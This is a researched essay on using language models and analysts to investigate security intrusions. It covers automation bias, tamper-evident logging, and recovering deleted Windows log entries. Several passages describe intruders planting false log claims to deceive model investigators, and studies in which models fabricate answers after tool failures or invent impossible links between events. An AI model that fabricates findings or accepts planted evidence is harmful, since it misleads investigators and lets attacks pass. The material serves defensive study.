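Language models don't tire as human analysts do, so they read the last alert of the night the same way as the first. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that large companies receive upwards of 3,000 security alerts a day and that in many organizations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. (A SOC, or security operations center, is the team that watches an organization's systems for intrusions.) Without a model, much of the queue would realistically go unread.

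Analysts have the advantage in **knowledge of the organization**, at least for now. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, put a model assistant into a working university security operations center and studied the 108 tickets that six analysts ran through it. The assistant marked 40 of them uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same pattern, a connection through a Cloudflare tunnel, which gives outsiders a route to a machine inside a network. The analysts knew that students on this network set up such tunnels all the time, but none of the assistant's tools contained that information.

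Local knowledge can expose a planted claim. An analyst may know that the backup team never works on Sundays, or that the administrator named in a maintenance note left in March. Local knowledge can also help the intruder, because an analyst who dismisses network tunnels as something students do all the time would dismiss a hostile one too.

A phone call may be the analyst's best way to check a planted claim. Calling the administrator named in the note can settle whether the maintenance took place, provided the analyst takes the number from the staff directory and not from the note. The examiners in Sunde and Dror's experiment could not make such a call, so their results may understate what a team can do. A model can ask a colleague only if its harness lets it send the question and wait for the answer.

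**Consistency** may be less of an advantage for the model than the human examiners' poor agreement suggests. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, found that adding uninformative text before a simple pronoun-choice task shifted models' answers substantially and systematically. Even a model that always gives the same answer to identical input may change that answer when an irrelevant log line comes first.

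A particular weakness of language models is that copies of the same model tend to be deceived by the same story. Human examiners disagree so much that a story that deceives one may not deceive the next. If a story has a 30% chance of deceiving each of ten analysts at ten companies, and they judge independently, the chance that it deceives all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If the ten companies instead run the same model with the same prompts, their errors are linked and the chance could be much closer to 30%.

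The copies aren't perfectly alike in practice. The review tools in the pull-request experiment sometimes changed their verdicts when they reviewed the same deceptive code change again, and each company's surrounding evidence differs. Breitinger and colleagues add two limits on an intruder who prepares a story to fool a commercial product. The intruder needs the same version as the investigator, because prompts probably change with each release. An intruder who doesn't know which product the investigator uses needs a story that works on several.

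### When the reviewer trusts the model

Many organizations expect a human reviewer to catch the model's mistakes. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 892 online posts by security practitioners, who mostly described models as decision support and rarely gave them full control. How much protection human review provides depends on automation bias.

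In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) measured the bias at Microsoft, using the company's own product. 167 professional analysts each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group of 52 worked without the product, 56 saw its verdict and a short reason for it, and 59 received the emails in an order set by the product, with no mention of AI.

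The product had made no errors on these emails, so Bono created some. For a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365, for example, Bono changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached the reason the product had given for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. The analysts therefore saw a wrong verdict with a plausible explanation, as a reviewer would if a planted claim had deceived the model.

When the product wrongly cleared the malicious email, analysts who saw the verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group (p = 0.001). When the product wrongly called a harmless email malicious, 54% of the analysts who saw the verdict made the same mistake, compared with 48% of the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

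The 29-point gap may overstate the effect of the verdict alone. The control group read its emails in random order, whereas the other analysts saw the suspected attacks first and the falsely cleared email among the last 20. Bono's published comparison for this error doesn't include the group that had the same order without the verdicts, so readers can't separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of the order.

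The analysts had reason to trust the product's "not malicious" verdicts. Bono had told them that 95% of those verdicts were correct, and this was true in their queue. Relying on an overall accuracy rate works well when errors are random, but an intruder who plants a claim chooses which verdict will be wrong.

Bono instead concludes from the same numbers that the product should close emails it judges benign without review, since analysts mostly agree with those verdicts anyway, and leave people to concentrate on the rest. Analysts working this way found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. The case for automatic closure is strong for ordinary phishing. But when an attacker writes evidence for the model to read, automatic closure removes the only person who might have disagreed with the model's verdict.

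In the university study of daily work, analysts kept the assistant's verdict on only 67% of tickets, struck out a third of its recommendations, and caught an internet address that the model had invented. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that the analysts stayed vigilant. However, all the verdicts they changed were "uncertain" or "malicious", and the published counts imply that they kept all 38 of the assistant's benign verdicts. Nobody checked the tickets independently, so those verdicts may all have been right, but the analysts' corrections give no evidence that they would catch a false clearance. On 26 tickets the analysts also deleted the uncertainty the assistant had expressed, so a later reader would not have seen it.

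Those analysts began to rely on the assistant once it attached screenshots of the services it had queried. The text-only model could not have produced these images itself, so they protect against invented results, but a screenshot of a planted log entry would still reproduce the false information.

The model and its reviewer also tend to err in the same direction. The models that Liu and Gao tested accepted false assurances more readily than false alarms, and Bono's analysts did the same with the product's verdicts. *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) describes research showing that the surer an AI lie detector is that somebody lied, the more people distrust it. Both the model and its reviewer are therefore less likely to question a note saying that everything is fine than one raising an alarm.

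Two checks are independent only if the second is as likely to succeed after the first has failed as it would be on its own. The chance that both miss an attack is:

P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(reviewer misses, given that the model missed)

If planted claims led a model to clear 30 of 100 attacks (a hypothetical figure), Bono's miss rates would give a rough idea of how many of those 30 the reviewer would also miss.

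| What the reviewer does | Reviewer's miss rate after the model's error | Attacks missed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the evidence without seeing the verdict | 17% | 5 |
| Sees the benign verdict and the reason for it | 46% | 14 |
| Sees nothing, because benign verdicts close automatically | 100% | 30 |

The first row is optimistic for an intrusion because it assumes that the planted claim deceives only the model. A reviewer who reads the same false log entry may believe it too. A reviewer is independent only if they have not seen the model's conclusion and they check a record the intruder could not change.

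### An experiment that would settle it

A direct comparison would extend the design proposed earlier for models to include analysts and pairs. Researchers would stage intrusions on a test network and keep their own record of every action, so they know what happened. They would add harmless cases that look equally suspicious, because otherwise a reader who flags everything would appear impossible to deceive. As in the earlier design, each case would have three versions, with a false note, a true note or no note. Every false note would conflict with a record the intruder could not reach.

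Four kinds of reader would work on the cases:

- analysts alone
- models alone
- analysts who see the model's draft from the start
- analysts who record their own verdict before opening the draft

The last group is for testing a known way to reduce reliance on an AI's advice. In research cited by Liu and Gao, people relied less on the advice when they had to decide before seeing it.

The analysts and models would all need the same search tools and time limit. Each analyst would see only one version of a case, and each model would work through every case several times, starting afresh each time. To measure the value of being able to phone someone with questions, the researchers could play a system administrator who answers analysts and models alike but is available in only half the cases. The researchers should count "inconclusive" verdicts separately, because "inconclusive" is often the right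 answer to a planted claim.

The main result would be the increase in missed attacks when a false note replaces a true one. The raw miss rate can't answer the question.

| Invented result | Missed with a true note | Missed with a false note | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| Models alone | 10% | 30% | 20 points |

Here the false note changes more of the models' verdicts than of the analysts', but the models still miss fewer attacks. The third column is more useful for choosing who should investigate, and the fourth for deciding what to double-check.

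At rates like these, the experiment would need about 240 verdicts on hostile cases for each of the four percentages in the table to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between the two rises, assuming the verdicts are independent. Detecting the five-point difference shown would take about 2,200 for each. Collecting that many is inexpensive with models but not with analysts, so a practical study could only establish whether the gap is large.

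When an analyst is paired with a model, researchers should report how often the analyst misses an attack that the model has already missed, and compare this with how often analysts working alone miss the same attack. They should also log whether each analyst and model opened the record that contradicts the planted note. Any that never opened it need a better search procedure. If they saw the contradiction and still believed the note, they need a rule for weighing sources.

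## Collecting records the intruder could not change

Independent sources can expose a false record, but someone usually has to arrange to collect them before the break-in. Tampering is common enough to plan for. Analysts found signs of it in 72% of attack investigations, according to a figure cited in *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022). Research on automated detection mostly sets the problem aside. Heinzl and Nissl checked 38 papers on systems that detect intrusions from records of activity on a machine (*SoK: Timestamps Are Not a Time Model*, 2026). In 28 of them, the researchers trusted the evidence or put tampering out of scope, and none of the 38 explained which conclusions would still hold if records were deleted, delayed or forged.

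### Ranking sources by the access needed to falsify them

The usual way to obtain independent sources is out-of-band collection, recording or storing evidence on a system that the intruder on the monitored machine does not control. The table lists sources roughly from easiest to hardest to falsify.

| Source | Access needed to change a stored record | What an intruder can do without that access |
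|---|---|---|
| Files on the compromised machine | Any account that can write to the file | Little, but few intruders lack this access |
| Logs on the same machine | Usually administrator rights | Supply false details, such as a username |
| Logs forwarded to another server | Administrator rights on that server | Remove entries before the machine sends them, or send false ones |
| Network sensor | Control of the sensor or its storage | Encrypt the traffic, or use a route the sensor does not cover |
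| Cloud provider's audit log | Rights over the stored log files, plus the provider's signing key to hide the change | Use stolen credentials, so that the log names the wrong person |
| Write-once storage | Physical access, to destroy or replace the medium | Send false entries for storage |

This order assumes each system has its own credentials. If one administrator password works on both the web server and the log server, the forwarded logs are no safer than the local ones. An investigator should therefore rank sources by whether the intruder's known accounts could reach them.

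Amazon's CloudTrail records actions in a customer's cloud account and delivers the log files to the customer's own storage, where anyone with enough permissions can delete them. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* suggests requiring a second authentication factor to delete the files used to verify the logs.

Ahmad and colleagues note that somebody must replace a write-once drive when it is full, and that a remote administrator has to read it through an operating system that may be compromised. An investigator can avoid that risk by connecting the drive to a clean machine. Network sensors miss activity inside a machine, and a company's sensors do not cover an employee's home network.

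A source also has to record continuously. In a small set of trials reported in *Exploring Agentic AI in Anti-Forensics*, Ofeimun, Orji and colleagues (2026) found that periodic scans missed trace removal that took less than a second, while continuous auditing in the operating system's kernel recorded it.

### Hash chains

A tamper-evident log is built so that a calculation can detect later changes to its entries. The calculation uses a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short value of fixed length. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that produce the same value.

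A hash chain includes the previous hash in each new one:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), m(i))

Here m(i) is the text of entry i, H is the hash function, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. In the example below, an intruder has changed the third entry from "backup creates account svc2" to "backup runs nightly job". The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| i | Entry now in the log | Original hash | Hash recalculated from the current text |
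|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:10 backup logs in | 4f1c | 4f1c |
| 2 | 02:11 backup lists accounts | 9ab0 | 9ab0 |
| 3 | 02:14 backup runs nightly job | e27d | 1c58 |
| 4 | 02:16 backup copies a file | 03f6 | b94e |
| 5 | 02:19 backup logs out | 8d21 | 60a7 |

The third hash no longer matches. The fourth and fifth don't match either, although nobody touched those entries, because each calculation includes the hash before it.

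Checking the hash chain catches a careless intruder, but not one who recomputes the chain. The formula is public, so an intruder who can write to the log can recalculate the last three hashes and replace the originals. The altered log then passes the check.

Storing the latest hash elsewhere prevents this. If another system had a copy of 8d21, the investigator would see that the chain now ends in 60a7. One stored hash protects all five entries but not entries added later, and it can't show which entry changed. An investigator with separate copies of the second and fourth hashes could narrow the change to the third or fourth entry.

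CloudTrail applies the same idea to whole files. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, it produces a digest file containing the hashes of the log files delivered in the last hour and the digital signature of the previous digest. AWS says the checking tool starts with the newest digest and works backward through the earlier ones. An intruder in the customer's account can recompute the hashes but doesn't have Amazon's key for signing them.

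### Keys that the machine erases

A machine that is often offline can't keep sending its latest hash to another system. For this case, Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, added secret keys that change after every entry. They used a message authentication code (MAC), a check value that only somebody with the key can calculate. Leaving out the encryption of the entries, the method works like this:

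1. The machine and a trusted computer agree on a secret key, A(1), before logging starts.
2. For each entry, the machine calculates the chain hash h(i) and the code MAC(A(i), h(i)), and stores both with the entry.
3. The machine calculates the next key, A(i+1) = H(A(i)), and permanently overwrites A(i).
4. The trusted computer later recalculates all the keys from its copy of A(1) and checks the codes.

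Suppose the intruder takes over after the fifth entry and finds A(6) in memory. The hash function can't be reversed, so the intruder can't recover A(3), A(4) or A(5). The intruder can still rewrite the third entry and recalculate the hashes, but can't produce matching codes for entries 3 to 5.

The trusted computer must check every code to catch this. Schneier and Kelsey treated a correct code on the latest hash as proof that all earlier entries were intact. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik (2008) showed that this check fails after a break-in. The intruder can leave the old codes in place, add a sixth entry and use A(6) to give it a valid code. Anyone who checks only the newest code will accept the altered log.

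Software errors can also break a sound design. Many Linux systems come with journald, a logging program that can seal its log with changing keys. It seals at fixed intervals, for example every 15 minutes, so an intruder can forge entries from the interval in which the break-in happened. Dörre and Ottenhues (2023), in *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, found three other serious flaws in version 252 of systemd, the package that contains journald. One let an intruder forge entries for any past time without the checking tool detecting them. Another let an intruder remove the end of the log undetected, and the third affected which entries appeared when someone filtered the log. Dörre and Ottenhues proposed patches, so an investigator should find out which version wrote and checked a sealed log before relying on the result.

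### Logs built as trees

Checking an entry in a hash chain can require processing the whole log. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) arranges the hashes in a tree instead. The log server hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single top hash remains.

Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates this with four records. To check the first record, a reader hashes it, combines the result with the hash of the second record, then combines that with the joint hash of the third and fourth. The final result should equal the top hash. The reader needs two hashes from the server and does not see the other three records.

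Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. In a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, checking one entry takes 20 hashes from the server, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a 3 KB proof, where a hash chain might have required 800 MB. If a model investigator's report relied on a few log entries, a reviewer could check each one without obtaining the full log.

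The reader needs a trustworthy copy of the top hash, since an intruder who controls the log server can build a new tree. Crosby and Wallach assume that the server may be hostile from the start, so its clients pass each signed top hash to independent auditors, who compare the hashes. The auditors can demand a short proof that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. A server that has gone back to an older version and added new entries to it can't produce this proof. The tree gives no protection if nobody audits the log.

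### When the end of the log is missing

Deleting the newest entries is harder to detect than changing an old one. If an intruder removes entries 4 and 5 from the example, the remaining three still form a valid chain, and each entry's code is still valid.

In Schneier and Kelsey's method, the machine writes a closing record and erases its last key when it finishes a log. A finished log without that record is suspicious. But a log still in use doesn't have one yet, and the trusted computer doesn't know how many entries to expect.

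Ma and Tsudik solve this by combining the codes into one running value. After each entry, the machine updates the value with the new code, then erases both the code and the old value. An intruder who arrives after entry 5 finds only the value for all five entries. To pass off a three-entry log as complete, the intruder would need the value from after entry 3, which the machine has already erased.

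However, a failed check doesn't show which entry is missing or altered. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) narrows down the location by periodically saving an encrypted copy of the running value. The encryption is necessary because an intruder who could read a saved value could restore it and delete the entries after it.

A machine with a network connection can more simply send its log's entry count and latest hash to another system at regular intervals. If the last message reported 5,000 entries and the log now contains 4,800, at least 200 are missing. An intruder can still alter or delete entries written after the last message without this check detecting it.

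### The interval between an event and its protection

All of these methods leave a gap if the machine does not protect an entry as soon as the event happens. On Linux, the kernel, the core of the operating system, first puts a new entry in a memory buffer. A logging program then collects it and writes it to disk or sends it off the machine.

Log entries wait in a buffer before the log's protection applies to them. *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020) showed that an intruder who gains control quickly enough can remove entries during this wait. The paper puts the usual wait at 25 to 250 milliseconds.

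The wait can be much longer. In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar measured delays of about 1 to 10 seconds under heavy load for auditd, the standard Linux audit program, and sysdig, a popular alternative. A faster research system, eAudit, had a typical delay of 75 milliseconds under heavy load but averaged close to 10 seconds on a nearly idle machine, because it kept a separate buffer for each processor core and could leave entries waiting in the buffers of inactive cores.

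Mishra and Sekar also timed attacks that turn an ordinary account into an administrator account. The three fastest of 15 recent attacks took 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds, including the time to stop the logging program. All three would have finished well before these loggers had saved the evidence.

If log entries stay unprotected for an interval w after they are written, an intruder who gains full control at time t cannot change or erase entries written before t − w. In an 8-millisecond attack, the intruder could erase every entry from the attack if the interval were 5 seconds, but an interval of 5 milliseconds would protect the entries from the first 3 milliseconds.

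The danger is serious but limited to a short period before the intruder takes over the machine. If an intruder used an ordinary account for two days before gaining administrator rights, and the machine was forwarding its log entries during that time, those two days of entries would be protected. The record of how the intruder gained those rights may still be lost. If the machine used standard auditd under heavy load, an investigator should treat at least the last 10 seconds before the takeover as unprotected.

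### Systems that shorten the interval

Making the machine wait until each log entry is safe is too slow. Ahmad and colleagues measured about 54,000 separate writes per second to a fast drive, while a modern machine can produce hundreds of thousands of log entries per second. Writing 2,000 blocks at a time was up to 78 times faster, so logging systems save entries in batches.

HardLog, the system that Ahmad and colleagues built, treats events differently according to their risk. Before the machine starts a program or changes permissions, it waits until all earlier log entries are on a separate device, where it can add entries but not change them. Entries about more frequent events, such as reading a file, reach the device within 15 milliseconds. The average slowdown was 6.3%. HardLog needs the extra device and a modified kernel.

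*The HitchHiker's Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches* (2024) reports that copying each log entry immediately to isolated memory on the same machine can slow the machine by up to 52.6%. The paper's design lets entries collect briefly, then removes the operating system's access to them at a fixed deadline. Like HardLog, this design needs special hardware.

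KennyLoggings attaches an authentication code to each log entry in the kernel as soon as the entry is created. An intruder can still delete the entry but can't hide the deletion. Paccagnella and colleagues, who built KennyLoggings, measured a slowdown of 8% to 11%. Mishra and Sekar found that KennyLoggings and a successor made programs run six to ten times slower on one core under heavier loads. They reproduced slowdowns of around 10% with the lighter loads used in the original tests, so an organization should test a logger with its own workload.

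Two newer designs run on Linux without special hardware or a modified kernel. They use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. One of them, Nitro, which Zhao and colleagues presented in October 2025, detects tampering. In stress tests, it ran 10 to 25 times faster than earlier systems and lost almost no entries, while the other loggers lost 31% to 98%.

WinSeal, which Mishra and Sekar developed at about the same time, sends entries to a locked-down server as quickly as possible. Active processor cores also empty the buffers of inactive ones, which removes the long delays that Mishra and Sekar had found in eAudit. The delay usually stayed under 5 milliseconds and peaked below 10. WinSeal can also add authentication codes, so that deleting entries during the remaining delay leaves evidence.

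| System | Time in which an intruder can remove entries | Reported slowdown | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| auditd | About 1 to 10 seconds under heavy load | Over 300% on average under heavy load | Standard Linux |
| KennyLoggings | No limit, but deletion is detectable | 8–11%, far more under heavy load | Modified kernel |
| HardLog | Up to 15 ms, none before critical events | 6.3% | Audit device and modified kernel |
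| Nitro | About 1,000 times WinSeal's, but deletion is detectable | About 6% | Standard Linux |
| WinSeal | Usually under 5 ms | 9.5%, or 15% with tamper detection | Standard Linux and a reliable connection |

The slowdowns come from different workloads, so they give only a rough comparison. The Nitro figures in the table come from Mishra and Sekar, who have an interest in the comparison. WinSeal's short delay depends on the network, and even an interruption of under a second lets entries pile up on the machine. Mishra and Sekar therefore recommend tamper detection for laptops and other devices that are often offline, fast forwarding for ordinary servers with good connections, and both for the most valuable systems.

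A log can fail verification without tampering because, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, an ordinary crash can destroy hashes or codes still in memory. Overload can also cause losses, and an intruder without administrator rights may create an overload on purpose. In the older designs, one lost entry made all later ones unverifiable. WinSeal numbers its entries and ties each key to a number, so an investigator can still verify the entries that follow a gap.

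### What verification cannot establish

Successful verification proves that nobody changed an entry after the system protected it. It does not prove that the entry was true. Imagine that these three entries all pass:

- 02:03: failed login, username "j.meyer"
- 02:14: account "backup" gains administrator rights
- 02:20: scheduled maintenance started by the backup team

The username in the first entry shows only what somebody typed. The 02:20 entry is even weaker evidence, because by then the intruder may have controlled the machine and written the entry. Schneier and Kelsey explain that no security measure can protect entries written after the takeover, since the machine then logs whatever the intruder wants. HardLog's designers ignore such entries.

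Nobody knows when an intruder took over a logging machine, as Crosby and Wallach warn in their slides. An investigator therefore has to estimate the time of the takeover, preferably from a source outside the machine, and treat later entries as unconfirmed. If a network sensor recorded a connection to the intruder's server at 01:50, for example, even the 02:03 entry becomes doubtful.

An ordinary program should verify protected logs, because verification is an exact calculation. The harness should then report the result to the model narrowly, for example as "unchanged since 02:20, written after the suspected takeover". A label such as "verified" would make the model more likely to accept the maintenance entry as true.

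Verification also can't reveal an event that no sensor recorded. If the intruder switched off logging at 02:21, the records up to that minute can pass every check even though the rest of the attack is missing. If the machine normally sends a short signal to another system every minute, the gap is at least visible there, though a crash or a network fault would cause the same gap.

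## Finding deleted and edited log entries

An intruder can keep an event out of a log by clearing the whole log, stopping the logging service, removing selected entries, or preventing the system from writing the entry. The table lists the traces each method tends to leave on Windows, which gives every type of event a number.

| Method | Trace that tends to remain | Innocent cause to rule out |
|---|---|---|
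| Clearing a log | Event 1102 or 104 | An administrator cleared it |
| Stopping the logging service | Event 1100, then a period without entries | Ordinary shutdown |
| Removing selected entries | Missing record numbers, or a difference from the forwarded copy | Crash, damaged file or collection fault |
| Suppressing events before they are written | Event 4719 or 1104, or one type of event stopping while others continue | Policy update or full log |

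Windows writes event 1102 every time somebody clears the Security log, according to Microsoft's *1102(S): The audit log was cleared*. Splunk's *Detection* also looks for event 104 in the System log. But an intruder may delete the log file directly, according to the entry *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. The absence of event 1102 therefore doesn't prove that the log is complete.

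Other traces can survive a cleared log, such as Windows Prefetch files, which show that a program ran. *Extending Detection Engineering to Digital Forensics* (2026) recommends using such traces to supplement logs, but warns that an intruder with administrator rights can delete them too. Windows keeps at most 1,024 Prefetch files, so a busy machine soon loses the older ones.

According to LogRhythm's *Event Details*, Windows records event 1100 when the logging service shuts down. The service stops whenever the computer shuts down, so an investigator should check whether the computer shut down at that time. If it kept running, the investigator should find out why the service stopped. VandenBrink (2019), in *Investigating Gaps in your Windows Event Logs*, describes attackers stopping the service to edit a log.

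Suppression is harder to find because events that Windows never wrote leave no gap in the record numbers. The change that caused the suppression may still be in the log. Microsoft's *Queries for the WindowsEvent table* lists event 4719 for a change in audit policy, the settings that decide which events Windows records. An intruder can also set a log to reject new entries once it is full, and MITRE ATT&CK's *Indicator Removal* suggests watching for event 1104, which reports that the Security log is full.

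### Record numbers, headers and regular activity

Each entry in a Windows log has a record number, normally one higher than the last. If the numbers jump from 512 to 516, three entries are missing. The numbers also show the order in which Windows wrote the entries, even if the intruder changed the clock.

A gap in a log's record numbers can have causes other than deliberate deletion. trackr.live's *EventRecordID Gaps Catch Crude Deletion*, a specialist blog post, explains that a crash can lose unsaved entries, and that filters or overloaded collectors can leave entries out of the central copy. Large gaps on many machines at the same minute suggest a collection fault. A small gap on one machine that is otherwise reporting normally is more suspicious, but a single parsing error could also cause it.

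Mismatches within a log file's structure can also mean that somebody edited it. Wassenaar (2019), in *Export corrupts Windows Event Log files*, explains that a log file consists of blocks called chunks, and each chunk's header gives the number of records in it and the first and last record numbers. Every record also stores its own number and time twice, once in a header and once in the content.

However, Windows' export function creates mismatches. It renumbers the record headers from 1 and gives each header the time of the following record, or zero for the last one. The header times are wrong by microseconds to days, depending on how often the machine logged events. Wassenaar found that some forensic tools displayed these header times, so a model using one of them could build a false timeline from a log that nobody had tampered with. If every header is shifted in the same way, export is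 the likely cause, and a copy of the log taken from the disk should show whether it is.

Investigators can also look for gaps in normally regular activity. If a server logs a backup every 15 minutes but has no entries between 02:15 and 03:30, the service may have stopped or somebody may have removed that part of the log. This check won't catch an intruder who removes only the incriminating entries.

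### The DanderSpritz log editor

In 2017 a group called The Shadow Brokers published DanderSpritz, a set of hacking tools that allegedly came from the US National Security Agency. One of them, eventlogedit, removes individual entries from Windows logs. Fox-IT's *Detection and recovery of NSA's covered up tracks* (2017) explains that the tool renumbers the later entries and recalculates the file's checksums, which are values used to detect damage. The usual checks for missing entry numbers and incorrect checksums therefore don't detect the edit.

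Fox-IT also found that the "removed" entry was still in the file. The tool had altered the record before it so that log viewers treated the hidden entry as surplus data and skipped it. None of the viewers Fox-IT tried displayed the entry, but it wrote a program that recovers the full entry, including its original number, time and message. A recovered entry is especially valuable because it shows what the intruder wanted to hide.

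Recovery works only until something overwrites the hidden data, and trackr.live describes other tools that blank it out, so an investigator who recovers nothing can't conclude the log is intact. Fox-IT recommends also running the program on archived logs and backups. A copy forwarded to a log server should still contain the entry, although Fox-IT expects an advanced attacker to compromise that server first.

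A model investigator that reads the log through an ordinary parser never receives the hidden entry, so better prompting won't help. The harness has to run a recovery program on the original file and give the model the results.

### Salt Typhoon's missing logs

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research team, found that the hacking group Salt Typhoon routinely cleared five Linux logs during its campaign against major US telecommunications companies: the history of typed commands, the authentication log, and the records of each user's last login, of all logins and of failed logins. The group kept access to one network for more than three years. Reports of the campaign appeared in late 2024, and the US government later confirmed them.

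The group also built a tool called JumbledPath, which captured network traffic through a chain of compromised devices and tried to clear logs and impair logging along the way. An investigator tracing the traffic back through the chain could find the relevant records missing on each device.

Cisco Talos advises watching for gaps or unusual drops in logging and for unexpected changes in network traffic. It also found that the intruders had added addresses they controlled to the devices' authentication server settings. Authentication server logs are normally a good independent source on who logged in, but a genuine server has no record of a login that another server approved. In this case, an investigator should first check which servers each device was using.

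### Three missing entries

Suppose that a central collector holds records 41,200 to 41,260 from one server, which makes 61 entries, while the server's own log shows 58 for the same period. This example is invented. The three entries found only on the collector are:

- 41,223: new account "svc2" created
- 41,224: "svc2" gains administrator rights
- 41,231: "svc2" logs in

The investigator should first confirm that both copies come from the same log and cover the same period. Overwriting is unlikely because Windows overwrites the oldest entries first, and the three missing entries are from the middle of the log. If the file isn't damaged and a second parser also fails to find the entries, somebody probably deleted them from the server after it had forwarded them.

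The comparison doesn't show who removed the entries. More than three events may be missing, since both copies would lack anything the intruder suppressed or deleted before it was forwarded. The surviving copies don't prove that the person using "svc2" was the intruder, although the choice of which entries to remove makes that a good lead.

Comparing record numbers alone can give the wrong answer if the intruder used a tool that renumbers entries.

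| Copy | Record numbers | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Collector | 41,200 to 41,260 | 61 |
| Server, not renumbered | 41,200 to 41,260, without 41,223, 41,224 and 41,231 | 58 |
| Server, renumbered | 41,200 to 41,257 | 58 |

In the last case, the server's log seems to be missing only the three newest entries, as if somebody had copied it slightly too early. Comparing times and messages shows the editing, because the entry numbered 41,223 on the server is numbered 41,225 on the collector.

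### Why an empty result is hard for a model

An empty search result looks the same whether nothing happened, somebody deleted the entry, the sensor was off or the query was wrong. Models also have trouble noticing missing information even when they can see the complete version. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its items removed, then asked what was missing. Answers were scored by F1, which penalizes both missed items and wrong ones. On code changes, the best model scored 40%, while three models asked to find inserted lines instead all scored at least 86%.

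The best score on sequences of numbers was 96%, which is encouraging for spotting gaps in record numbers. But models did worse when fewer items were missing, and a careful intruder removes very few entries. Those models are now old. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar weakness in Qwen2.5 models, also old, which caught 71% to 86% of wrong items planted in an answer key but only 10% to 38% of deleted ones. The largest model found the most deletions but also proposed many additions that didn't belong.

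As with hash checks, an ordinary program should compare the two logs and give the model the result, such as "entry 41,223 is on the collector but not on the server". In tests by Fu and colleagues, marking each gap improved scores by 35.7% on average. When there is no second copy, the harness can list the records an event should have produced and check for each one. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a case in which a model judging a whole clinical note missed an omission that a fact-by-fact check found.

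The harness should also state clearly when a search has failed. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), the model confidently made up an answer in 6% to 26% of runs with a faulty tool. The rate reached 38% when the tool returned partial data, but the model usually reported the failure when the tool refused outright. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that adding a sentence that named a failure state to the prompt cut false answers about tenfold. An edited log is harder to handle because it is partial data with no error message.

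Four follow-up queries help to separate the explanations:

1. **Does the same search find a known event?** The investigator can use a harmless login from a day when logging was working. If the search misses it, the query is probably wrong.
2. **What else did the source record during that period?** If it recorded nothing, the sensor may have been off. If only one type of event is missing, somebody may have suppressed it.
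3. **Are there signs of deletion?** These include clearing events, missing record numbers and differences from the forwarded copy.
4. **Does an independent source show the activity?** A remote login, for example, should also appear as a connection on a network sensor. If the sensor recorded one, the log is incomplete.

If the first three queries find no fault and the independent source shows nothing either, the event probably didn't happen. The report should still describe the search, as in "Neither the server log nor the network sensor recorded a remote login between 02:00 and 03:00, and both were working." That is more accurate than "nobody logged in", because an intruder may have used a route that neither source covered.

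### When a model fills the gap

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Alerts to Intelligence*, present SHIELD, which uses a language model to find attacks in a computer's logs. Like most researchers on automated detection, they assume that nobody has tampered with the logs, though they acknowledge that advanced attackers might and suggest tamper-evident logging as a defense. SHIELD's 98% precision on one set of logs therefore can't be expected to hold after an intruder has edited the logs. *APTInvestBench* (2026), which tested eleven models, warns that performance with one set of log sources doesn't reliably predict performance with another.

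SherAgent, the system Li describes, is built to work around missing entries. If a search for a file finds nothing useful, SherAgent widens it step by step, for example by dropping the file extension and then searching the parent folder. When no record connects two events that seem related, it can add a link labeled "potential correlation" and later check whether the link makes sense.

SherAgent found the attacker's point of entry in 110 to 113 of 125 real cases with missing log data, depending on the run. The company's earlier model-based workflow found it in 65 to 74. Another 25 cases had too little evidence to find the entry point. SherAgent wrongly claimed success in two or three of them and the earlier workflow in 17 to 22, though Li had chosen these cases because the earlier workflow had failed on them. Data was missing for many reasons, including expired logs and faulty collection as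 well as anti-forensics, so the results don't show how well SherAgent would do against an intruder who chose what to delete.

Such an intruder could lead the model to infer a false story. For example, the intruder could delete the record of how a malicious program arrived, and leave a record of an employee downloading a file one minute before the program ran. The model might then infer that the employee had downloaded the program. SherAgent made a similar mistake without any known deception. Several browser processes could have led to a malicious connection, and it wrongly chose the one closest in time. Li also warns that attackers could put misleading text in logs, and suggests cross-checking it against the rest of the investigation, which again requires an independent source.

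Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HunterAgent*, tested how often models invent links when logs are missing. They removed 30% of the log data in four collections of attacks and had an agent based on GPT-4o, an old model, search the rest. Between 56% and 62% of the attack paths it reconstructed contained an impossible link, such as a program running before the file containing it existed. The HunterAgent system used the same model to suggest links but had an ordinary program check them against surviving records, which cut the figure to 6% to 7%. When the model reviewed its own suggestions instead, the figure was 25% to 29%.

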